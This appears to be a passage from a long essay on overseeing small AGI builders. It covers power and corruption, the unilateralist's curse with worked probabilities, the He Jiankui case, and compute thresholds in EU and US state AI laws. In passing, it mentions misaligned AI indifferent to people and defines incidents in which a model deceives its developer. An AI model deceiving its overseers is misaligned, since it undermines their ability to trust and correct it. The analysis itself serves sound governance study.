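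Some desires necessarily make g large because other people's success frustrates them. Only one person can have the highest status, and someone who wants to see his rivals beaten can't be satisfied if they flourish. Unselfish desires conflict too. The commenter who objected to equal votes in Arbital's scheme accepted that growing wealth could satisfy people who want happy, normal lives. But many people also care how the world as a whole turns out, and satisfying one such preference uses resources that another would need.

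Yudkowsky adopted the goal of carrying out everybody's considered wishes in an attempt to be fair, without claiming that those wishes matched his own. In a comment under *What I Think, If Not Why*, he told Hanson that he was not "so much of a mutant" as to have a natural taste for that goal.

In a follow-up post a few days later, in December 2008, he asked Hanson how he would use unlimited power without taking over the world. Unlimited power removes most of the usual excuses for tyranny. A ruler who can't be overthrown has no need to crush his enemies or watch for rebels, and if he does so anyway, it is because he enjoys it. Doing nothing is also a choice, because it leaves people sick whom he could cure. The thought experiment gives some support to the 2010 argument, since rulers who oppress people out of fear would no longer have a reason to, though those who like being obeyed still would.

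A real builder would not start with unlimited power, though. He would first have to get past rivals and governments, and would have all the old excuses while he did. In his reply, Hanson compared the situation to a dozen people around a ring of power on a pedestal. He said he would take the ring himself if he thought somebody was about to grab it, no deal was possible, and he expected to use it better. He accepted that the others might kill him first. People can therefore end up competing for sole control without particularly wanting to rule. The OpenAI founders' fear of Hassabis in 2017 was partly of this kind.

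### Evidence on motives and power

The evidence on what people do with power comes mostly from history and laboratory games. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) write that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history, and argue that such people often rise to power. With advanced AI, one of them could threaten humanity's survival or cause suffering on an enormous scale.

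The dictators who did the most harm give us good reason to take malevolence seriously, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is among builders. Studying their traits tells us little about how many leaders had the same traits and did less harm. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours rates the problem as potentially among the best to work on, but it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top areas.

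In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues used games played for real rewards to test whether power changes people who are not unusually bad to begin with. A leader decided how much he and his followers would receive. He could benefit the group or choose an option that increased his own earnings and reduced the total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more corruptly when they had more followers or a wider choice of actions.

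The second study followed 240 participants over time. Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and high testosterone at the outset. People who scored as more honest made fewer antisocial decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This result probably matters most for AGI, because it suggests that an honest founder behaves better at first but may still get worse.

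Mead and colleagues (2018) studied how power corrupts. They suspected that it increases a person's sense of entitlement, particularly in people with high testosterone. They took saliva samples from 206 people and told each of them that they had the best leadership score. They then made half of them "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and gave the other half equal control. The University of Melbourne's account of the experiment is titled *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*.

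The harmful effect of power appeared in both of Bendahan and colleagues' samples, and a different team using a different task found a related pattern. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than an exact repetition by independent researchers. The testosterone result deserves more caution than the effect of power. If the 240 participants fell evenly into four groups, with high or low power and high or low testosterone, comparing the 120 powerful leaders with the other 120 would give a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations. Testing whether power matters more at high testosterone means comparing two differences between groups of 60, which doubles the standard error to 0.26. An effect would then have to be about half a standard deviation to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The real study is somewhat more precise than this because the same people made repeated decisions.

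*Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose*, a LessWrong post, cites two older experiments, the Stanford prison experiment and Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, as evidence that ordinary people can become monsters when their situation changes. The Stanford experiment is weak evidence, because Thibault Le Texier went through its archives and reported in 2019 that the experimenters had coached the guards. Milgram's study has held up better. Jerry Burger repeated part of it in 2009 and found similar levels of obedience. But Milgram studied how people respond to orders, and an AGI builder would be the one giving them.

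The same post has a more useful argument, which doesn't depend on either experiment. It suggests that evolution may have given people conditional rules, such as exploiting others only when they are sure to get away with it. A person who has never been in that position wouldn't know he had such a rule, and could sincerely promise to use power well. Once he had the power, he would harm others for selfish reasons while persuading himself that he was helping them. If so, his sincerity beforehand is very weak evidence of how he would use power. The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but this kind of self-deception is familiar from politics.

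These results apply only loosely to AGI builders. Participants in these games control small sums for a short time and aren't serving a cause they believe in. A builder has spent years on his project, usually among colleagues who know him, and may care about his reputation with future generations. These differences could make him behave better, but they could also make him behave worse, since a man who thinks he is saving the world can excuse a great deal. The experiments make it unsafe to assume that a decent builder will stay decent, but they can't be used to estimate how likely he is to change.

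### Choosing trustworthy builders

If motives are the problem, one remedy is to choose the right people at the start and then leave them alone. The Singularity Institute had a plan of this sort. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* lists the qualities its researchers would need, including about the mathematical ability of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, altruism, trustworthiness and deep commitment to reducing AI risk. It concedes that perhaps almost no one on Earth qualifies. The institute would therefore find people with the mathematical talent, train them in rationality and AI risk, keep those who became committed, and give the best a three-month trial.

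*Building toward a Friendly AI team* says members must be "trustworthy" because much of the research would be dangerous if it reached people who cared less about safety. A commenter took this to mean that members wouldn't take the ideas to Google. In this sense, trustworthiness is loyalty to the project, which a founder who secretly wanted to rule would also look for in his staff. But the public needs people who would oppose the project if it went wrong.

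Another commenter doubted that altruism was the right trait to select for, arguing that a highly rational person would be quite unsure about morality and would suspect flaws in every idea, including his own. The plan also seemed to allow for only one philosophy specialist, so nobody else on the team would be able to catch that person's mistakes.

Better tests of character might help. 80,000 Hours reports that Althaus and Baumann suggest developing better measures of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. Suppose 5 percent of candidates are malevolent, and that a test catches 80 percent of them while wrongly rejecting 10 percent of the others. Of 1,000 candidates, 865 would pass, and 10 of those would be malevolent, or about 1.2 percent. For a team of ten, the chance of including at least one malevolent person would fall from 40 percent to about 11 percent:

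1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40 

1 − 0.988^10 ≈ 0.11

That is a large improvement to get from a test, if such a test existed and clever candidates couldn't fool it. But a founder who picks his own team is unlikely to reject himself, and in a small group the founder matters most. Testing him would be useful only if outsiders gave the test and could act on the result, which would already be outside oversight. The test would also have to be repeated if power changes people, as the experiments suggest.

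Commenters on the post about conditional rules proposed choosing people who might be less corruptible, such as lifelong meditators or hopelessly geeky researchers, or giving the power to a committee whose members had not sought it. Another commenter replied that a group trying to build artificial general intelligence is by definition self-selected for seeking power. The group could hand the final decision to others, but it might not believe that they would decide better.

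A more promising suggestion in the same discussion was to fix the AI's goals early, while the builders still have ordinary motives and before they can profit from changing them. Other people would have to be watching and able to punish anyone who broke the commitment. Selection and early commitment therefore seem to work better alongside oversight than in place of it. They are still worth having, because an honest team makes an overseer's job much easier.

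### A human ruler or a misaligned AI

Some people would prefer a human dictator to an AI that nobody controlled. *The Need for Human Friendliness* argues that a future with Yudkowsky as emperor might fall short of the best possible, but would be far better than any outcome with an unfriendly AI and probably better than the present. A human ruler would presumably want other people around, if only to admire him, and would share most of the feelings that make life worth living. An AI with an arbitrary goal might have no use for people.

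Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that the builder's aims would make no difference until someone had solved alignment. He thought that if ordinary terrorists built an AI to spread their religion, it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, which would be no worse for humanity than filling it with tiny smiling faces. He worried more about brilliant, well-intentioned researchers with venture capital, because they were more likely to build AGI first.

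That argument is weaker now. Developers can already get their systems to follow instructions fairly well most of the time, though nobody knows whether this will hold for much more capable ones. A builder with partial control can do a lot of deliberate harm before anyone has solved alignment, and may later lose control of the system.

The case against preferring the human is that a cruel ruler with an obedient AI could be worse than extinction. A misaligned AI would probably be indifferent to people, whereas a sadist would want them to suffer and could keep them alive for it. Put extinction at 0, life under an ordinary selfish ruler at 0.6, and life under a sadist at −10, where 1 is a good future for everyone. If s is the chance that the ruler is a sadist, human rule is better than extinction when:

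0.6 × (1 − s) − 10 × s > 0

This holds when s is below about 6 percent. If life under a sadist is worth −100 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.6 percent. Most people would probably guess that fewer than 6 percent of AGI builders are sadists, but could not say with any confidence that fewer than 0.6 percent are.

Builders have an interest in presenting the choice as one between their rule and extinction, because almost any ruler seems better than extinction. That comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody builds the system yet, or that someone builds it under effective checks. But it still matters when deciding how many projects there should be. Putting all the work into one careful project should make a fatal accident less likely, but it also gives a few people a better chance of ruling everyone else.

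## Why a well-meaning builder can still be wrong to proceed

Suppose a builder doesn't want to rule, get rich or impose a creed, and power wouldn't change him. He will switch his AGI on only if he thinks it will do the world more good than harm, but he can be wrong about that. If there are several such builders and any of them can act alone, the one who acts will probably be one of the more mistaken.

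### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any one of several parties can, without the others' agreement, take a step that affects everyone. Each party estimates the step's value with some error, so a harmful step will happen if just one party overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial.

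One historical example is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people in the nineteenth century could have released them, but there were hardly any wild rabbits there until 1859, when a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm and would be good for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The arithmetic is short. Let V be the true value of the step to the world, and let N be the number of parties who could take it. Each party's estimate is V plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A party acts if its estimate is above zero. If V is −1, a party acts wrongly when its error is greater than 1, which has probability:

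p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a normal error falls below x. Nobody acts only if all N parties avoid the mistake, so the chance that at least one acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For five parties, the chance is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58 percent. The table gives the chance for other numbers of parties and for worse projects.

| Parties able to act | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
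| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 29% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |

Nobody in this model is selfish, and the parties overestimate the value of proceeding as often as they underestimate it. But the party with the highest estimate decides whether to proceed. The highest of five such errors averages about 1.16, so when the true value is −1, the highest estimate averages slightly above zero.

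The model measures V in units of the typical error, so the last column shows only that five parties almost never take a step that is terrible relative to that error. Nobody has built an AGI, and informed people disagree enormously about what one would do, so the typical error is presumably very large. A project could therefore be disastrous and still be only one typical error below zero.

In many fields the curse does little damage because somebody catches the mistake later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who should pass on a promising malaria drug that may have side effects, because later testing is meant to find them. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for weakly regulated fields and for new technologies, and he says future AI combines all three. He also thinks small companies have less to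 worry about than large ones, because governments can more easily regulate their products away afterwards. That exception would not cover a small company that built an AGI nobody could withdraw.

### Shared mistakes and chosen colleagues

Real builders' errors are correlated because they read the same papers, train similar networks and argue with the same people. The table below keeps V at −1 and shows how often five parties would take the harmful step under different rules. The correlation ranges from 0, where their errors are unrelated, to 1, where they all make the same error.

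| Correlation of errors | Any one of the five can act | A majority must agree | They act on their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because five parties who all make the same mistake behave like one. Shared errors also make consultation much less useful. A builder who consults four friends gains very little if all four learned about alignment from him. *The power of low correlations* makes a similar point about Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add context to posts. Community Notes needs users with different views, because people who think alike are unlikely to correct one another.

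Sharing evidence, unlike sharing errors, makes each party less likely to be wrong. If five parties each hold a separate piece of evidence and show it to the others, they should all arrive at roughly the average estimate, which is wrong far less often than any one party's estimate.

A small team may look like several independent judges, but it usually counts as one. Suppose 1,000 researchers have the skills to join a project whose true value is −1, and about 160 of them misjudge it as good. A founder who needs 20 people can fill every post from those 160. If the true value were +1, about 840 would think it good, and he could fill the posts just as easily. In both cases all his staff think the project is good, so he can't tell from their agreement which case he is in. He would learn more by asking the people who turned him down.

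Staff who develop doubts tend to leave, so the remaining team becomes more confident without having learned anything. The Singularity Institute planned to keep the recruits who became committed, which would have had the same effect. A large laboratory also selects its staff, but it hires so many people for so many reasons that some sceptics are likely to remain.

### How a builder could defer

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that parties in this situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole takes such steps no more often than it should. A small AGI builder could follow the principle in several ways, some much more restrictive than others.

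The least restrictive remedy is for the builder to correct his own estimate. Sensible bidders at an auction do this, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated the prize the most. A builder could ask what his project is worth assuming that everyone else who could do it has considered it and declined. In one version of the model, a party on its own should act on any estimate above 0, but each of two parties should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and each of four for 1. Four parties who follow this rule take a step worth −1 about 9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they ignore it. They still take a step worth +1 about 94 percent of the time.

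A builder can do this without contacting anybody, but people are bad at it. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes the overbidding as robust in laboratory experiments. In one of them, construction managers who bid for real contracts at work did no better than students. People improve with experience, but a builder of the first AGI won't have any, and may not get a second try. He also has to guess how many rivals he has, and his restraint achieves less if they don't hold back.

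He could instead pool his estimate with those of other groups able to build AGI. He would exchange plans and test results with them and act on the joint verdict. Pooling has the best results in the model, but his plans may be information he should not spread, and even well-informed people often continue to disagree.

If they do, he could keep his own opinion but let a majority of those able to build AGI decide. If a vote is impossible, he would predict how it would go. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so a prediction is weaker protection than a vote. Limiting the vote to those able to build AGI also tilts it towards going ahead, because it excludes some people who never learned how only because they decided long ago that nobody should build one. MIRI, for example, gave up building and would have no say. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's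 Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, add that outsiders may lack the crucial information, and that giving it to them may itself be the dangerous step.

The most familiar course is to defer to an institution, such as a law, a regulator or a professional rule. If no suitable one exists, the builder would wait and help create it. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975. National law is limited because if twenty countries each decide for themselves whether to allow AGI, the most optimistic country's decision determines the outcome for all of them.

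None of these arrangements requires the person who checks the builder to be wiser than the builder. Bostrom and colleagues show this with an arbitrary rule that only the tallest person may decide. With five parties and a project worth −1, the rule cuts the chance of a mistake from 58 percent to 16 percent, because the decision no longer automatically falls to whoever is most hopeful.

An independent overseer whose consent is necessary does better still. If the overseer misjudges projects as often as each builder does, a single builder goes wrong only when both misjudge the project, and the chance falls from 16 percent to about 2.5 percent. With five builders and one overseer, it falls from 58 percent to about 9 percent. The overseer will also reject 16 percent of projects that are worth +1. That drawback seems worth accepting for something as dangerous and irreversible as AGI, as long as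 the overseer's errors are independent of the builders'.

### Good acts that deference would have stopped

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that history favors people who acted alone. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The post argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, so a general rule of deference would mostly slow progress.

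Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal deference might well have made history worse. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably would not have. They reply that we may remember lone successes better than lone failures. They also think past societies may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse partly offset the excess, and that modern science, which rewards being first, may no longer need that correction.

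The examples also differ greatly from AGI. Semmelweis could compare death rates between hospital wards, and could have stopped the handwashing if it had done harm. Ellsberg could not take the Pentagon Papers back, but he was exposing powerful people to outside scrutiny, while an AGI builder who refuses review is avoiding it. An employee who reports such a builder may also be acting alone. The 2013 version by Bostrom and colleagues warns that conformity can help already powerful groups stay united, so an employee in an inner circle should probably care more about what the public would want than about what colleagues think.

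Majorities can also be wrong. If everyone in a field overestimates a project's value by 1 on average, and its true value is −1, each person's estimate is as likely to be above zero as below it, so a majority vote is no better than a coin toss. A field whose members mostly work for companies trying to build AGI could easily share such a bias. That is a good reason to include outsiders in the vote. Trusting a single builder from the same field would not solve the problem, because that builder probably has the same bias.

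Vetoes produce the curse in reverse. If a project is worth +1 and any one of five overseers can block it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 58 percent. Anyone who thinks AGI would cure most diseases should take this problem seriously. A single overseer or a majority vote would avoid most of it. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." This keeps most of the benefits of dissent, since a builder who defers can still publish his arguments and try to change the decision.

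### If a worse rival will act first

A builder may agree with all of this and still think he has to hurry, because somebody more reckless will otherwise get there first. OpenAI's founders felt something like this about Google's DeepMind. The argument can be sound. Let a be the chance that his own AGI causes a catastrophe, b the chance that the rival's would, and r the chance that the rival finishes if he stands aside. If finishing first would stop the rival, he makes the world safer by going ahead when:

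a < r × b

If a is 20 percent and b is 40 percent, he should proceed only when r is above 50 percent. But suppose r is 90 percent and finishing first would stop the rival only half the time. The chance of catastrophe if he proceeds is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 34 percent, compared with 36 percent if he stands aside. Proceeding lowers the risk by less than 2 percentage points, and may well raise it if his entry makes the rival hurry.

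All these figures are his own guesses, and the curse applies to them too. The builder with the lowest opinion of the others has the strongest reason to act. If five builders each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, made this kind of mistake. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. His fear was reasonable in 1939, but he had no good way to check it.

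Fear of a rival also changes how much risk people will accept. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that rational leaders might accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing a war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states' decisions about whether to race and finds that the choice depends on whether the potential cost of an unaligned superintelligence outweighs the expected payoff. If it does, even a selfish state has reason to stop. A small builder can't sign treaties as states can, but it can make the same comparison.

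Even when the rival is real, the argument supports speed much more than it supports refusing review. Take the figures above, with a at 20 percent and b at 40 percent. Suppose the rival is equally likely to finish at any time in the next two years, our builder is ready now, and a review would cut his own risk from 20 percent to 15 percent. If the review takes one month, the rival finishes first with probability 1/24, and the overall risk is:

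(1/24) × 0.40 + (23/24) × 0.15 ≈ 0.16

This is better than the 20 percent he would face without a review. The review is worthwhile unless it takes more than about five months. So the builder has good reason to ask for a fast review, and perhaps to worry that the reviewer will leak his work to the rival. If the rival really is days away, even a fast review may be too slow. But then the builder should be able to show somebody the evidence, and a reviewer who has seen both projects can judge it better than he can. The rival can make the same argument about the builder, and if overseers accepted it from everyone, they would never review anybody.

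### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, and Dr He said he wanted to protect them. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, experts immediately answered that doctors could already prevent fathers from passing on the virus without editing genes.

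The field had a norm against this. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* records that a 2015 summit declared it irresponsible to use such editing in the clinic until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus". Cohen (2019) reports in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies* that Dr He himself told a meeting in California in early 2017 that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be extremely irresponsible. Five weeks later, Dr He applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethics approval.

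His motives were probably mixed. The application compared the project to in vitro fertilisation, which had won a Nobel Prize, and he later looked for investors in a company for "genetic medical tourism". But he seems to have sincerely believed he was helping families, and he was still wrong.

Dr He's manuscript claimed that the hospital's ethics committee had approved the study and that he kept its director informed. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, the hospital denied reviewing the study and said somebody had forged the signatures. Chinese investigators also concluded that he had forged the ethics papers, and that his team had sent other people to take blood tests in place of the couples (*Making sense of it all* quotes their findings). *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions in the field of biomedical research in China* adds that neither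 the university nor the hospital supervised the work effectively, and that the rules he broke had little legal force and no real penalties.

He Jiankui also reviewed his own project. Begley (2019), in *For Rules on Creating 'CRISPR babies' from Edited Embryos, Scientists Call a Do-over*, reports that He told the 2018 summit he had followed guidelines from a committee of the US national academies. That committee had admitted that its criteria were necessarily vague, and someone who applies vague criteria to his own project is likely to conclude that it meets them.

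The informal review is more instructive, because it nearly worked. A publicist who worked for Dr He later counted about sixty outsiders who had known or suspected what he was doing. Cohen describes how several tried to dissuade him. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, discouraged the experiment. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy, told him he was risking the child's health, and asked not to be kept informed. Greely (2019) lists several academics who say they advised against the work but who told nobody else. Dr He therefore heard other people's estimates, many of them negative, and ignored them. Nobody who objected had both the power to stop him and the duty to use it. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposes an international channel for such warnings.

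*The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) reports that his university and 122 Chinese scientists condemned the work. A Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lesser sentences. All three had pleaded guilty, according to *Human genome editing*. He hasn't changed his mind. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that people had not been ready for what he was doing, according to Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*. He now edits genes in mice at a Beijing laboratory.

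Just after He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, MIT Technology Review predicted that someone would do it again, in another country if China stopped it. But *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags in booming Chinese industry* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that as of July 2026 he was still the only researcher known to have implanted edited embryos. Somebody may have done it secretly, and his prison sentence may have deterred others. Still, nearly eight years without a known second case is decent evidence that "someone else will do it anyway" can be false even when many laboratories have the technique.

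The tighter rules that followed didn't fix everything. McCarthy reports that a girl died in a gene-editing trial at a leading Shanghai hospital in 2025. The hospital's ethics board concluded that the treatment had definitely contributed, but the penalties were minor. Neither the doctors nor their institutions disclosed the death, which became public only when journalists reported it.

Dr He's case differs from AGI in several ways. He put three children at risk, and perhaps their descendants, whereas a failed AGI could harm everyone. He also needed patients, embryologists and a clinic, so many people had a chance to notice, while a small AI team may need only rented computers. His field had a clear norm against what he did, and nearly everyone condemned him for breaking it. No such norm covers AGI, which some of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build, so a small builder can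 say he is only doing the same. The strongest check on Dr He, imprisonment, came after the babies were born. That punishment can deter others from editing embryos, but punishing an AGI builder could deter others only if the courts survived the first failure.

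## How outside bodies could find a small project, and which laws reach it

To oversee a project, an outside body must know that the project exists and have rules it can enforce. In May 2003, on SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superhuman intelligence, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin in Madison argued that the government should regulate AI. Yudkowsky asked him to describe one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said nobody who called for regulation had yet managed to do this.

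Yudkowsky (2003) had given some of his reasons earlier that month in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that he could not produce guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them. He did not believe that government workers could tell whether an AI was safe by looking at its design, and he saw no chance of forcing an unwilling builder to make a Friendly AI.

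### Hibbard's regulation

Three days after the challenge, in the same email thread, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) proposed a rule for any machine that learns, meaning that its responses change over time, and can do at least N mathematical operations a second. The rule would allow such a machine only one initial goal, human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Drawing on the opinions of various experts, he guessed that N should be 10^15. He wanted a number low enough to rule out intelligence well above the human level but high enough to leave ordinary computing alone.

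His rule would not apply to most weather models, however fast the machine, because they don't learn. People with harmless learning programs that needed a faster machine could apply for exemptions case by case, and inspectors would check how they used the machines.

Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule. The stricter way would let only a government project like the Manhattan Project develop learning machines above the limit. The milder way would also allow private projects, but the government would license them and put inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that the project complied.

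He would have looked for illegal projects by watching the chips and the experts. Chips are everywhere, but few factories make them, so he suggested building a check into every chip above a certain speed. The check would detect when many chips were working closely together on one problem and shut them down unless they had an inspection certificate. Or shops could sell only slower chips, and the faster ones would go to inspected server centres. Police would recruit informers, because many people know something about a project this ambitious, and some of them take bribes or fall out with one another. Treaties like those on weapons would set up international inspectors.

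Hibbard admitted that no plan could cover everything and listed some "wild cards". A new technology might let anyone with 100 million dollars build computers that do 10^30 operations a second. A small project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to build an AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

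Yudkowsky's reply, as Hibbard quoted it the next day, criticized the AI's goal. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that wanted to see signs of happiness could drug everybody, or replace them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent machine would know that happiness means things like family, freedom and a worthwhile job. In the quoted passages, Yudkowsky did not object to the chip checks, licences or informers.

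That half of the proposal has held up much better. A limit on computing avoids Yudkowsky's earlier objection, because an official can count operations without understanding the design. Yudkowsky had also agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, since people who didn't understand what they were doing might use one to build AI by brute force. In 2025 his institute, now called MIRI, published a draft treaty that contains most of Hibbard's enforcement scheme.

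### Speed and total operations

An Nvidia H100 chip does 989 trillion operations a second on paper, 1 percent below Hibbard's limit for an entire machine. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI treaty, put the price of 16 of these chips at about 500,000 dollars in 2025, or roughly 31,000 dollars each. Hibbard linked to a photograph of a Japanese supercomputer to show what sort of place would produce the first machine intelligence. That supercomputer did 4 × 10^13 operations a second, and one H100 does about 25 times as many, though with less precise numbers. A PlayStation 5 does about 10^13 operations a second, which is above Hibbard's limit of 10^11 or 10^12 for chips on open sale.

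A speed limit therefore goes out of date quickly. It also has little to do with how capable the trained system is, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast can produce the same model by training ten times as long. A patient builder could stay under Hibbard's limit and train for years.

Later rules mostly use a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a legal duty or a ban applies. They measure it as the total FLOP used in training, which a developer can work out before starting and which doesn't depend on the chips used. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Keep the Future Human, an essay on how to stop AGI, makes a more basic case for regulating computing, because the only known way to make powerful, general AI takes massive computations.

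A threshold on total compute is hard to check by inspection, because an inspector can count the chips in a room but not the operations they did last year. It works only if builders report honestly or somebody keeps track of the chips.

### Four laws with compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

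Three American states have passed their own laws on large AI models. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of the largest developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

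California, New York and Illinois use the same two tests. A "frontier developer" is someone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York copied the compute test from California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the revenue test too, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

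| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Dates | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Builders who keep their models off the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 | Everyone below 10^26 FLOP; smaller firms from the heavier duties |
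| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California |

At the rental prices used earlier, a training run costs about $14 million at the European threshold and $140 million at the American one. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-5 below the American threshold and Kimi K2.5 below both.

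### The duties of a ten-person company and a lone developer

The number of employees makes no difference under the state laws. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include an individual, so a lone developer or a ten-person company that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would be a frontier developer. The table gives the duties in those two states.

| Duty | Anyone below 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Above 10^26, revenue over $500 million |
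|---|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement with the state | No | No | Yes |
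| Hire an outside auditor every year (Illinois only) | No | No | Yes |

A company like Safe Superintelligence, which has billions of dollars in funding but presumably very little revenue, would fall in the middle column if it crossed the compute threshold. The duties in that column would not necessarily reveal that the project existed. The company has to publish facts about a model only when it releases one. A critical safety incident is, roughly, one in which somebody has died or been hurt, a catastrophic risk has done harm, or a model has deceived its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A ten-person company that trained a very powerful model, kept it private and had no such incident would not have to tell either state anything.

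Large developers have to identify themselves. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, New York will publish a list of those that have filed their disclosure statements, but small builders won't be on it.

The compute test already spares almost all young companies the paperwork, which is presumably why legislators added the revenue test. Anyone who can spend 140 million dollars on a training run can also afford an auditor. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a company that keeps its best system for its own use may have nothing to sell. The revenue test does cover some rich founders, since the revenue of other businesses under the same control counts towards the 500 million.

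The original version of New York's RAISE Act also covered cheaper models trained to imitate a larger one, if the computing cost more than 5 million dollars. But its duties fell only on developers that had spent over 100 million dollars in total on computing for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended definitions have no test for imitation. The California Legislature acknowledged the gap in *California SB 53* (2025), which finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need additional legislation.

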